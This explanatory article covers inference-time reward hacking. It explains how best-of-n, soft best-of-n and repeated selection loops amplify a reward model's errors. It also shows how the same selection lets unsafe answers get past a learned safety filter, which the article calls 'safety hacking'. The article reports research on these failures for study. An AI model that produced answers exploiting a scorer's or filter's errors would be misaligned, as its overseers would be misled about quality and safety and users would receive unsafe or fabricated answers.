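# Inference-time reward hacking: how selecting and reusing high-scoring answers amplifies a reward model's errors

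## Selecting a model's answers with a learned score

Inference-time reward hacking is a failure of systems that use a learned score to choose among a language model's answers. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes by sampling. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The same question therefore gets different answers on different runs, some better than others. A developer with a second model that can score answers can draw several and return the one with the highest score. This takes more computation at inference (the running of a finished model, as opposed to its training) but needs no retraining, and it often helps. However, the score only estimates quality. Picking the highest of many estimates favours answers whose quality the score overstates,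 and if the selection is strong enough, the answers can get worse while their scores keep going up.

### Where the score comes from

The scoring model, called a *reward model*, is trained to take a prompt and an answer and output one number, which should track how good the answer is. Developers usually train it on comparisons, because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The participant preferred the longer answer.

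To turn many such choices into a score, a developer takes a pretrained language model, removes its output layer and puts in a layer that produces a single number $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Training then adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

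$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, people should prefer it 73% of the time. If it scores 3 points higher, they should prefer it 95% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own, and a reward model that added 10 to every score would fit the data equally well.

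Developers want answers with a high *true reward*, meaning actual quality, but they can compute only the *proxy reward*, the reward model's score. The South African example suggests why the two differ. The participant may have liked the correct name, the length or the polite caveat, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. The people who compare answers also vary in expertise, attention and values, but the standard model treats them all as one judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as the compression of truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one number, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

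The high-scoring answers that get selected may also be rare or absent in the collection the reward model learned from. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore doesn't show that the score is safe to use for selection, as Liu and colleagues point out. They list repetitive, overlong and stylistically exaggerated text among the kinds of writing that reward models have scored well and people have judged poorly.

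### Best-of-n and its softer relative

The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the distribution of answers before any selection. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions; here, an action is a whole answer.) *Best-of-n* draws $n$ independent answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

Best-of-n always takes the top score, however small its lead. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), Mayrink Verdun and colleagues introduced a gentler version, which draws the same $n$ answers but then chooses among them at random, with weights that grow with the score:

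$$P(\text{choose answer } i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{e^{\lambda r_1}+\dots+e^{\lambda r_n}}$$

At $\lambda=0$ every answer in the pool is equally likely, which amounts to no selection at all. As $\lambda$ grows, the choice approaches best-of-n. (Their paper defines $\lambda$ as a temperature, the inverse of the quantity in this formula; the convention above is the one that later work on reward hacking adopted.)

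Suppose a pool contains five answers to a factual question. Answers A to D are ordinary attempts of rising quality. Answer E is fluent, confident and well formatted, but it cites a source that does not exist. The reward model scores E highest, which makes it an *exploit answer*, an answer with a high proxy reward but a low true reward.

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Chance at λ = 0 | Chance at λ = 2 | Chance at λ = 10 | Top score only |
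|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20% | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% | 13.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 0% |
| D | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20% | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| E | 0.9 | 0.3 | 20% | 36.6% | 86.1% | 100% |
| **Average proxy reward** | | | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| **Average true reward** | | | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

At $\lambda=2$, the weight of E is $e^{2\times 0.9}\approx 6.05$ and the weights of all five answers add up to about 16.5, so E has a probability of roughly 37%. Mild selection helps because it moves probability away from A, which really is bad, and towards both D and E. Strong selection puts nearly all the probability on E.

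### How far selection moves the answers

A setting like $n$ or $\lambda$ is a knob on a particular method. To compare methods, researchers measure how far the selected distribution has moved from the reference policy, usually with the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a selected distribution $\pi$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

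The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on answers that the reference policy seldom gives. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. If the model could write only the five answers in the table, each with equal probability, the selected distributions, from left to right, would diverge from the reference policy by 0, 0.11, 1.13 and 1.61 nats.

The last of those figures is for a system that always returns E. Actual best-of-5 returns E with probability 67%, because five fresh draws would miss it about a third of the time, and its distance is 0.77 nats. In general, the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 0.81 nats for five draws and 3.6 for a hundred. Several earlier papers treated this upper bound as exact. The bound grows logarithmically, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

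The KL divergence also gives a target for selection to aim at. Suppose a developer wants a high proxy reward but wants to pay for every nat of movement, and so maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_p]-\frac{1}{\lambda}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_p$ is the proxy reward. The solution is the *exponentially tilted distribution*: take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each answer by $e^{\lambda r_p(y)}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. In the five-answer world the columns for $\lambda=2$ and $\lambda=10$ are exactly this distribution. For a real language model, nobody can compute it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain that the rescaling needs a sum over every possible answer, and that even drawing a single next token from the tilted distribution would take a sum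 over every possible continuation of the text so far.

Soft best-of-n avoids this by using only the answers it draws. Its distance from the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For scores between 0 and 1, the distance is at most $\sinh^2(\lambda/2)/n$ nats, which is 0.28 for $\lambda=2$ and five samples. The same guarantee at $\lambda=10$ would take about 20,000 samples. This bound is a worst case, so the real distance may be much smaller, but it makes sense that stronger tilting requires more samples, because a strongly tilted distribution can put most of its probability on answers so rare that a small pool will not contain them.

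### When selection counts as hacking

Khalaf and colleagues define *inference-time reward hacking* for selection methods with one setting, such as $n$ or $\lambda$, where raising the setting increases both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs when there is a value of the setting above which the average true reward is always lower than at that value, even though the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. The largest such value is the *hacking threshold*. In the table, the threshold is at a $\lambda$ of about 2.5.

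Under this definition, hacking begins when further selection makes the chosen answers worse on average. One bad pick is not enough, and neither is a winning answer whose score overstates its quality. Such overstatement almost always happens when someone picks the highest of several noisy estimates, and the chosen answer can still be a good one. Auction theorists call this overestimation the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth.

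A constant error does not affect selection. Suppose the reward model overstates every answer to a prompt by 5 points. Best-of-n returns the same answer as before. In soft best-of-n, the factor $e^{5\lambda}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The reward model in the table is within 0.1 of the true reward on four answers out of five, but it does harm because it ranks E above D. This is why Wang and colleagues call a proxy reward mis-specified when it fails to preserve the true reward's ranking.

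Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. Soft best-of-n also depends on the gaps between their scores, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$ and could push a system past its hacking threshold without changing the ranking.

### Fixed weights, feedback loops and training

In the cases so far, the language model does not change, and one selection does not affect the next. Liu and colleagues call a reward model used this way a reranker. An answer that exploits the reward model's errors can be selected only if the reference policy generates it on its own within $n$ draws.

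If the kept answers go back into the prompt, as examples to imitate or drafts to improve, they change the distribution of later answers. The weights are still fixed, but a language model's answers depend on its prompt. This is a *reward feedback loop*, a procedure in which answers kept for their score change the distribution of later answers. An exploit answer kept in one round can make similar answers more common in the next. This can happen, for instance, if the model can imitate several different reference policies and the examples make it more likely to imitate one of them.

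Unlike selection, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, and the change persists for every later prompt. The usual training objective is the same trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence as above, so training and selection both move toward the same tilted distribution and can exploit the same errors. The term "inference-time reward hacking" covers only cases where the weights stay fixed, whether in a single selection or in a loop.

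Laboratories have mostly reported selecting once by a learned score as a way to raise benchmark results. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, which has hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, using the equivalent of 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model. Anthropic had not included this method in the released model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, Anthropic sampled several attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. It discarded patches that broke visible tests and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The result rose from 77.2% for single attempts to 82.0%, though some unknown share of that gain came from the test filter.

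Parallel sampling has since become a product setting. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with parallel computation at inference. Parallel sampling doesn't require a learned score, however, because a system can take a majority vote instead. When developers do use a reward model, accuracy usually plateaus at several hundred samples, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

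Feedback loops are most visible in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. In training, these scores served as the reward for updating the weights of the proof-writing model. At inference, with the weights fixed, they guided a search that starts from 64 proofs of a problem and 64 separate checks of each. Every round keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average score and selects eight checks of each, preferably ones that report a fault. The model then writes a new proof from each pairing of a proof with one of its checks, adding 512 proofs to the pool. The search stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 checks. Because one model both writes and checks the proofs, a type of error that it fails to detect could in principle survive every round. But mathematical experts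 later marked the highest-scoring proofs and found five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) fully solved, which is good evidence that in this case the true reward rose too.

Other teams have adopted this pattern. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) uses the verifier's judgements to write new candidates and then selects again, instead of only ranking a fixed pool. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that repeated rounds of generating, verifying and refining raised a model's score on the advanced part of a proof benchmark from 40.7 in the first round to 53.4 in the fifth. The grader was another language model, so this score is itself a proxy reward. In September 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) described a system that refines proofs under a verifier's guidance and then runs a separate, compute-intensive selection stage. It scored 30 of 42 points at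 that year's olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Neither refining from several diverse proofs at once nor using alternative rules for ranking proofs improved the final result.

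## Best-of-n selection, once and in repeated rounds

Selecting by score gave DeepSeekMath-V2 better proofs, but in the five-answer table it led to a made-up citation. The difference comes from the answers the reward model ranks highest, since best-of-n returns little else once $n$ is large. This makes the method simple enough to analyze largely with mathematics, both for a single selection and for many rounds.

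### The winner's curse

The winner's curse can occur even when a reward model doesn't overestimate answers on average. Suppose an answer's proxy reward is its true reward plus an error, and the errors average zero over all answers. The errors of the winning answers still average above zero, because an answer usually wins partly by being good and partly by being scored too high.

Suppose true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 scores is then on average 2.5 points above the mean score, and half of that lead comes from true reward and half from error. With 64 answers, the lead is 3.3 points, split equally again. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the true reward, error makes up four fifths of the lead.

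Selection does no harm in any of these cases, because the winner still gets better as $n$ grows, even though it falls further short of its score. Hacking occurs only if, near the top of the ranking, answers with higher scores are worse.

### Best-of-n in percentiles

Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it helps to replace each score with its percentile $u$, the share of the reference policy's answers to that prompt that score lower. A random answer is equally likely to land at any percentile, and therefore falls below $u$ with probability $u$. All $n$ independent answers fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, and this is also the probability that the winner does. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

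$$p_n(u)=n\,u^{n-1}$$

The density of the winner's percentile is flat for $n=1$ and concentrates near the top as $n$ grows. The winner's average percentile is $n/(n+1)$, and at $n=64$ the winner comes from the top 1% of answers 47% of the time.

The KL divergence from the previous section follows in one line. The reference policy has density 1 everywhere, so

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

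because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the winner. The calculation assumes that no two draws ever tie. A real language model gives some answers a noticeable probability, and each of those occupies a whole interval of percentiles. Shifting probability around inside such an interval changes nothing about which answer comes out, so the true divergence is smaller and the formula is an upper bound.

The winner's average true reward is

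$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average true reward of the answers at percentile $u$. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, call $Q$ the calibration curve. Two reward models with the same curve do equally well under best-of-n at every $n$, however different their scores look. The usual benchmarks for reward models measure something else, as Gui and colleagues point out: they average accuracy over all answers, most of which best-of-n would never return at a large $n$.

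### A constructed example

Let the true reward equal the percentile $u$ up to 0.95 and be zero above it. The reward model in this invented case ranks 95% of answers perfectly, and the remaining 5%, which it ranks highest, are worthless exploit answers. The integral gives

$$V(n)=\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$$

| n | Winner's average percentile (proxy) | Winners that are exploit answers | Average true reward | KL bound (nats) |
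|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 | 3.17 |

The hacking threshold is 4. A developer who tested this reward model on random pairs of answers would find that it picks the better one about 90% of the time. Nearly all its mistakes are in pairs with one exploit answer. Few random pairs contain one, but a set of 64 draws contains at least one exploit answer 96% of the time.

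If the worthless share at the top is $\varepsilon$ instead of 5%, the same algebra gives a threshold of the largest $n$ that does not exceed $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is 10 for a share of 1% and 100 for one answer in 10,000. Rarer faults allow more selection but are harder to find in advance. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top share $\delta$ of answers can change $V(n)$ by at most $n\delta$ times the range of the true reward. An experiment with small $n$ can therefore miss the fault.

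### How often the curve can turn

In the example the true reward rises and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that nothing more complicated can happen. According to their theorem, the average true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or has exactly one turning point. That leaves four regimes:

- steady improvement;
- reward hacking, where the true reward rises and then falls;
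- "reward grokking", where it falls and then rises;
- immediate decline.

The theorem requires that raising the selection method's setting multiply the density by a factor that increases with the percentile, and that the derivative of the log-density with respect to the setting also increase with the percentile. Best-of-n meets both conditions, because going from $n_1$ to $n_2$ draws multiplies the density at percentile $u$ by $(n_2/n_1)\,u^{n_2-n_1}$, and the derivative is $1/n+\ln u$. The exponentially tilted distribution also meets them. The true reward only has to be bounded and non-negative.

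This last requirement is too weak, and as stated the theorem is wrong. Suppose answers have a true reward of 1 if they lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Then $V(n)=0.9^n-0.5^n+1-0.999^n$. This is 0.40 for a single draw, 0.60 at $n=4$, 0.06 at $n=64$ and 0.63 at $n=1{,}000$, so the curve turns twice. (The proof relies on a rule about how often an integral can change sign. The rule needs a fixed function inside the integral, but the function in the proof changes with $n$.)

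Gui and colleagues prove a version that holds. $V(n)$ never has more turning points than the calibration curve $Q$. If $Q$ only rises, so does $V(n)$, and if $Q$ has a single peak, $V(n)$ has at most one. In their argument, one more draw matters only if it beats the current winner, and the resulting change is $Q$ at the new winner's percentile minus $Q$ at the old one's. Averaging these changes over all the percentiles where they could occur can remove turning points but cannot add any.

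The repair matters in practice because developers would like to assume a single peak, which would make the first $n$ at which another draw stops helping the best $n$ overall. Without that assumption, a curve that has started to fall might recover, and one that has risen up to $n=256$ may turn at 10,000. Khalaf and colleagues also offer a shortcut for identifying the regime from the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest percentiles. The shortcut misclassifies the constructed example as steady improvement because the true reward there is flat at zero across the top 5%.

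For problems with right and wrong answers, two comparisons settle which of the four regimes applies, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain. Two draws beat one if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect answer more than half the time. For very large $n$, what counts is whether the highest scores among incorrect answers outgrow the highest scores among correct ones. If both groups have bell-shaped scores, hacking occurs when correct answers score higher on average ($\mu_c>\mu_w$) but incorrect answers vary more ($\sigma_w>\sigma_c$). The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly $n^\star$ draws, where

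$$\ln n^\star=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation of the incorrect answers is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 draws. If it is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000. Best-of-100 is therefore safe only in the second case, and a test of average accuracy could easily miss such a small difference in spread.

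### Measured curves

Plotting true reward against $n$ requires judging the quality of thousands of answers to each prompt, far more than people can supply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the proxies while recording the gold score. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The curve rises to a peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls.

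Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also more to lower it through overoptimisation. Penalising the divergence during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score there. Larger answer-writing models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones and overoptimised by about as much.

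Training the reward model on more comparisons helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports experiments with 8,192 answers per prompt and reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in gold reward grows roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Across that range, $M$ increases by a factor of 500, but $\sqrt{\ln M}$ increases by a factor of only 1.4.

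Khalaf and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they generated 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, and scored them with a reward model. They then defined the true reward as equal to the score everywhere except among the top-scoring answers, where it fell as the score rose. As expected, the average true reward rose with $n$ and then dropped. With this fault confined to the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n at a well-chosen $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around $n=50$ onwards. Because the team built in the fault, the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how common such faults are.

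The second test used proxies whose errors arose in training. A reward model called AlpacaRM, itself trained on human preferences, served as the true reward and labelled between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with either no noise or 25% noise in the labels. The team trained proxies of 44 million parameters on these comparisons and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs with noisy labels, AlpacaRM's score peaked and then fell while the proxy's kept rising. Where a proxy's scores disagreed with AlpacaRM's throughout, it was best not to select at all. These results are better evidence that ordinary training produces the harmful kind of error. But the proxies were about thirty times smaller than the model whose answers they scored, so the test gives little idea of how soon a current reward model would fail.

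Recent reward models do better in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks and ranked them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, accuracy never showed a statistically supported decline up to $n=256$. Accuracy clearly declined only when Tulu-3, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored answers to the harder benchmark without the questions. It peaked at $n=4$ and had fallen by 6 percentage points at $n=256$. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format did not reproduce the decline, so the unusual format may have caused it.

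### When errors have heavy tails

The frequency of very large errors determines whether the very highest scores still carry information about the true reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error, and study how the average $V$ among answers with $U>t$ changes as the threshold $t$ increases. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-cx}$ for every $c>0$.

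They prove two opposite results for errors independent of the true reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, in a slightly stronger sense than usual, and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true reward of the chosen answers falls back to the average of all answers as n grows. This is the "catastrophic Goodhart" of the paper's title, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If instead the probability of a large error shrinks faster than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of the chosen answers grows without limit.

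An answer can get an extremely high score because its quality is high or because the reward model's error is large. If the errors are bell-shaped, each further point of error is rarer by a larger factor than the last, so quality becomes the more likely explanation as the score rises, and the very highest scores belong to the best answers. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution of scale 1, each further point is rarer by the same factor, $e$, so an extreme score provides only a fixed amount of evidence. For example, if half the answers are correct, and correct answers have a true reward of 1 and the rest 0, an answer with even the highest score has only a 73% chance of being correct. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very large error is almost as likely as one a point smaller, so a bad answer is about as likely as a good one to get an extreme score.

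Gui and colleagues, who worked out these three cases for bounded true rewards, checked them in simulations with up to 512 draws. The true reward kept rising with bell-shaped errors and levelled off with Laplace errors. With clearly heavy-tailed errors (Student's t with up to 6 degrees of freedom), it declined at all six levels of correlation between score and true reward that they tried. A higher correlation delayed and softened the decline but did not prevent it. Errors from a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which are also heavy-tailed, caused no decline within 512 draws because the true reward returns to average so slowly.

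Heavy tails also undermine the KL divergence as a safety measure. Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy in KL divergence, by giving a tiny extra probability to answers with enormous scores. Bounding the reward removes this danger for a policy trained against the score. But if the developer bounds the scores with an increasing function, best-of-n still picks the same answer, because the ranking doesn't change.

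The result about the KL divergence doesn't require errors to be independent of quality, but the results about the true reward of the highest-scoring answers do, and Kwa and colleagues expect that assumption to fail in practice. If errors vary more for bad answers than for good ones, best-of-n can do worse than random choice even when the errors are bell-shaped. In one simulated case of this kind, Gui and colleagues found a decline even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

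Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts by Llama 2 7B-chat with Starling-7B, then a widely used reward model, and found a roughly bell-shaped distribution of scores. They took this as a sign, though not proof, that the errors also have light tails. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using public data with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at $n=2$. With three other models, selection did harm from the second draw on, and by $n=32$ accuracy had fallen by 17 percentage points for InternLM2-7B, 16 for Starling-7B and 8 for Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of them. Without information on which answers were correct, the spread of the top scores predicted these failures no better than chance. A bell-shaped distribution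 of scores is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to use for selection, and a model that is safe for mathematics may be harmful for code.

### Adding a safety filter

Many systems check answers with a safety model before ranking them. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies the simplest such system, which draws $n$ answers, discards those that a learned safety model scores below a cut-off, and returns the remaining answer with the highest proxy reward. *Safety hacking* occurs when the returned answer passed the safety model but is unsafe.

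A filter that lets through very few unsafe answers can still leave a high risk of returning one. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. Best-of-n returns one of them whenever it draws one, which happens 63% of the time at $n=100$ and 99% at $n=500$. The same risk can arise however small the average errors of the safety model and the reward model are, provided $n$ grows in inverse proportion to the unsafe share. More generally, Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking becomes certain as $n$ grows if the unsafe answers that pass the filter have a heavier upper tail of proxy rewards than the safe ones.

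To measure how often this happens with real models, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests from public test sets. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked them. A separate classifier from the HarmBench test suite determined which answers counted as unsafe. The rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% with one answer drawn per request to 13.4% with 256.

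An unsafe answer can win because no safe answer passed the filter, or because it outscored the safe ones that did. The first case became rarer as $n$ grew and accounted for only 1.6 percentage points at $n=256$, while the second accounted for 11.7. The team then replaced Beaver with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and kept the answers, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels the same. Safety hacking instead fell as $n$ grew, to 6.8%. This is strong evidence that the increase under Beaver came from the ranking. The percentages are less certain because the HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes. A more pessimistic selection rule, which limits how far selection can concentrate on a few answers, kept the rate closer to its starting point with Beaver but did worse than plain best-of-n with Skywork.

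Wachi and colleagues analyze only independent draws. They suspect that procedures that use earlier scores to guide later answers amplify the filter's errors more, but they have not tested this.

### Repeated rounds

There is one idealised case in which the effect of repetition has an exact formula. Suppose the winners of one round of best-of-n become the sampling distribution for the next, with the same reward model throughout. After one round, an answer falls below the original percentile $u$ with probability $u^n$. The winner of the second round falls below $u$ only if $n$ such answers all do, which has probability $(u^n)^n=u^{n^2}$. After $T$ rounds the probability is

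$$u^{\,n^T}$$

which is the distribution for a single best-of-$n^T$. Three rounds of best-of-4 therefore equal one best-of-64. In the constructed example, the rows of the table are also the successive rounds: the average true reward goes from 0.45 to 0.62 after one round of best-of-4, then to 0.39 and 0.04.

The selection pressure thus grows exponentially with the number of rounds, even though each round looks as mild as the last. A developer who tested best-of-4 on the original reference policy would find it beneficial and might see no reason to stop repeating it. The rarity of exploit answers offers little protection. If only one answer in a million is an exploit answer, a single selection stays below its hacking threshold up to $n=1{,}000$, but five rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to 1,024 draws. After ten rounds, equivalent to about a million draws, the average true reward is down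 to 0.35, and one more round reduces it to about 0.02. Repeated rounds also undermine the safety filter. If 1% of answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore everything else, best-of-4 returns an unsafe answer 4%, 15%, 47% and 92% of the time after one, two, three and four rounds.

The formula holds only if each round samples from exactly the distribution of the previous round's winners. Redrawing from a fixed pool of winners doesn't meet this condition, because no draw can score higher than the best answer already in the pool. A model that learns from the winners, by retraining or by reading them in its prompt, can produce new, similar answers, but it will match the winners' distribution only approximately.

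Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed the version with retraining. Their motivating case is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and the picks end up in public datasets used to train later models. In their mathematical model, users choose among $K$ samples with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward behind their choices. This is soft best-of-n with $\lambda=1$. Retraining changes the generator's weights between rounds, so this is not inference-time hacking, but the mathematics concerns only the distributions.

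For large $K$, each round multiplies the probability of a sample by $e^{r}$ and rescales. After $t$ rounds the factor is $e^{tr}$, so the outcome is the exponentially tilted distribution with $\lambda=t$. Each round of soft selection therefore adds to the selection strength, whereas each round of best-of-n multiplies it, but both converge to the same result. Under soft selection, the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and the distribution stops changing only when all remaining samples have the same reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this is the highest reward the initial model could reach, and that the variance of the reward goes to zero. The theorem applies to the reward used for selection, so if that is a proxy reward and the highest-scoring answers are exploit answers, the loop converges on them.

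In an experiment with small photographs of ten kinds of object, they generated 50,000 images per round, kept 2,500 and retrained the model on those. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second run, they rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it recognised. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the class frequencies drifted further and further apart, evidently because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. The second run is closer to how a reward model's errors would spread in practice, because the bias was unintended.

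Fresh real data holds the loop back. Suppose each round trains on $c$ curated samples for every real one. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if $c<1/(K-1)$, the distribution never gets further from the real data than

$$D_{\text{KL}}\le-\ln\!\big(1-c\,(K-1)\big)$$

while the average of $e^{r}$ still ends up above where it began. The condition is demanding. With four samples to choose from, it calls for more than three real samples per curated one, and at five to one the bound is 0.92 nats. In the photograph experiment, a ratio of two real images to one curated image was enough to keep the ten classes roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a while and then levelled off.

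A loop that stays close to the real data may still not be worth running. In the constructed example, suppose each round mixes best-of-4 winners with fresh answers from the original reference policy. With equal parts of each, the average true reward settles at 0.25, which is better than the collapse to zero without fresh answers but well below the 0.45 with no selection. With 80% fresh answers it settles at 0.46, so the fresh answers have removed the harm of selection but also nearly all of its benefit.

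Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, reach a similar conclusion for loops in which some of the choices follow the wrong reward. They consider sabotage, in which a company pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform, but the mathematics applies equally to unintentional errors. The true reward keeps improving despite the bad choices as long as its covariance with the wrong reward is positive. If the covariance turns negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and Wei and Zhang show that adding real data does not by itself restore the guarantee.

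The covariance between an answer's percentile and its true reward depends on which answers the model currently produces, so it can change sign during the loop. In the constructed example, it is 0.06 under the original reference policy. After one round of best-of-4, it is slightly below zero because most of the poor answers that the reward model ranked correctly are gone and the exploit answers remain.

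## Putting high-scoring answers back into the prompt

A language model can also build on high-scoring answers by reading them in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, analyse and test a simple loop of this kind, which they call Reward-Filtered Sequential Best-of-n. It samples one answer at a time, and any answer that scores high enough goes into the prompt for the next. In their tests, the loop found correct answers with fewer samples than best-of-n, but it can also spread the reward model's errors from one answer to the next.

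### The algorithm

The loop needs a prompt $x$, a reward model $r$, a threshold $\gamma$ and a budget of $n$ draws.

1. Start with a history that contains only the prompt.
2. Sample one answer from the language model, given the history.
3. Score the answer with the reward model.
4. If the score is at least $\gamma$, append the answer to the history. Otherwise leave the history as it is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $n$ answers.
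6. Return the answer with the highest score among all $n$.

Conference slides by Yu, Di and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with three sampled answers. The first scores 0.42 and is not added to the prompt. The second scores 0.82 and is added. The third, sampled with the second in the prompt, scores 0.87 and is selected.

The loop is ordinary best-of-n when the threshold is above every possible score, because the prompt never changes. Setting the threshold below every score puts all of the model's earlier attempts in the prompt.

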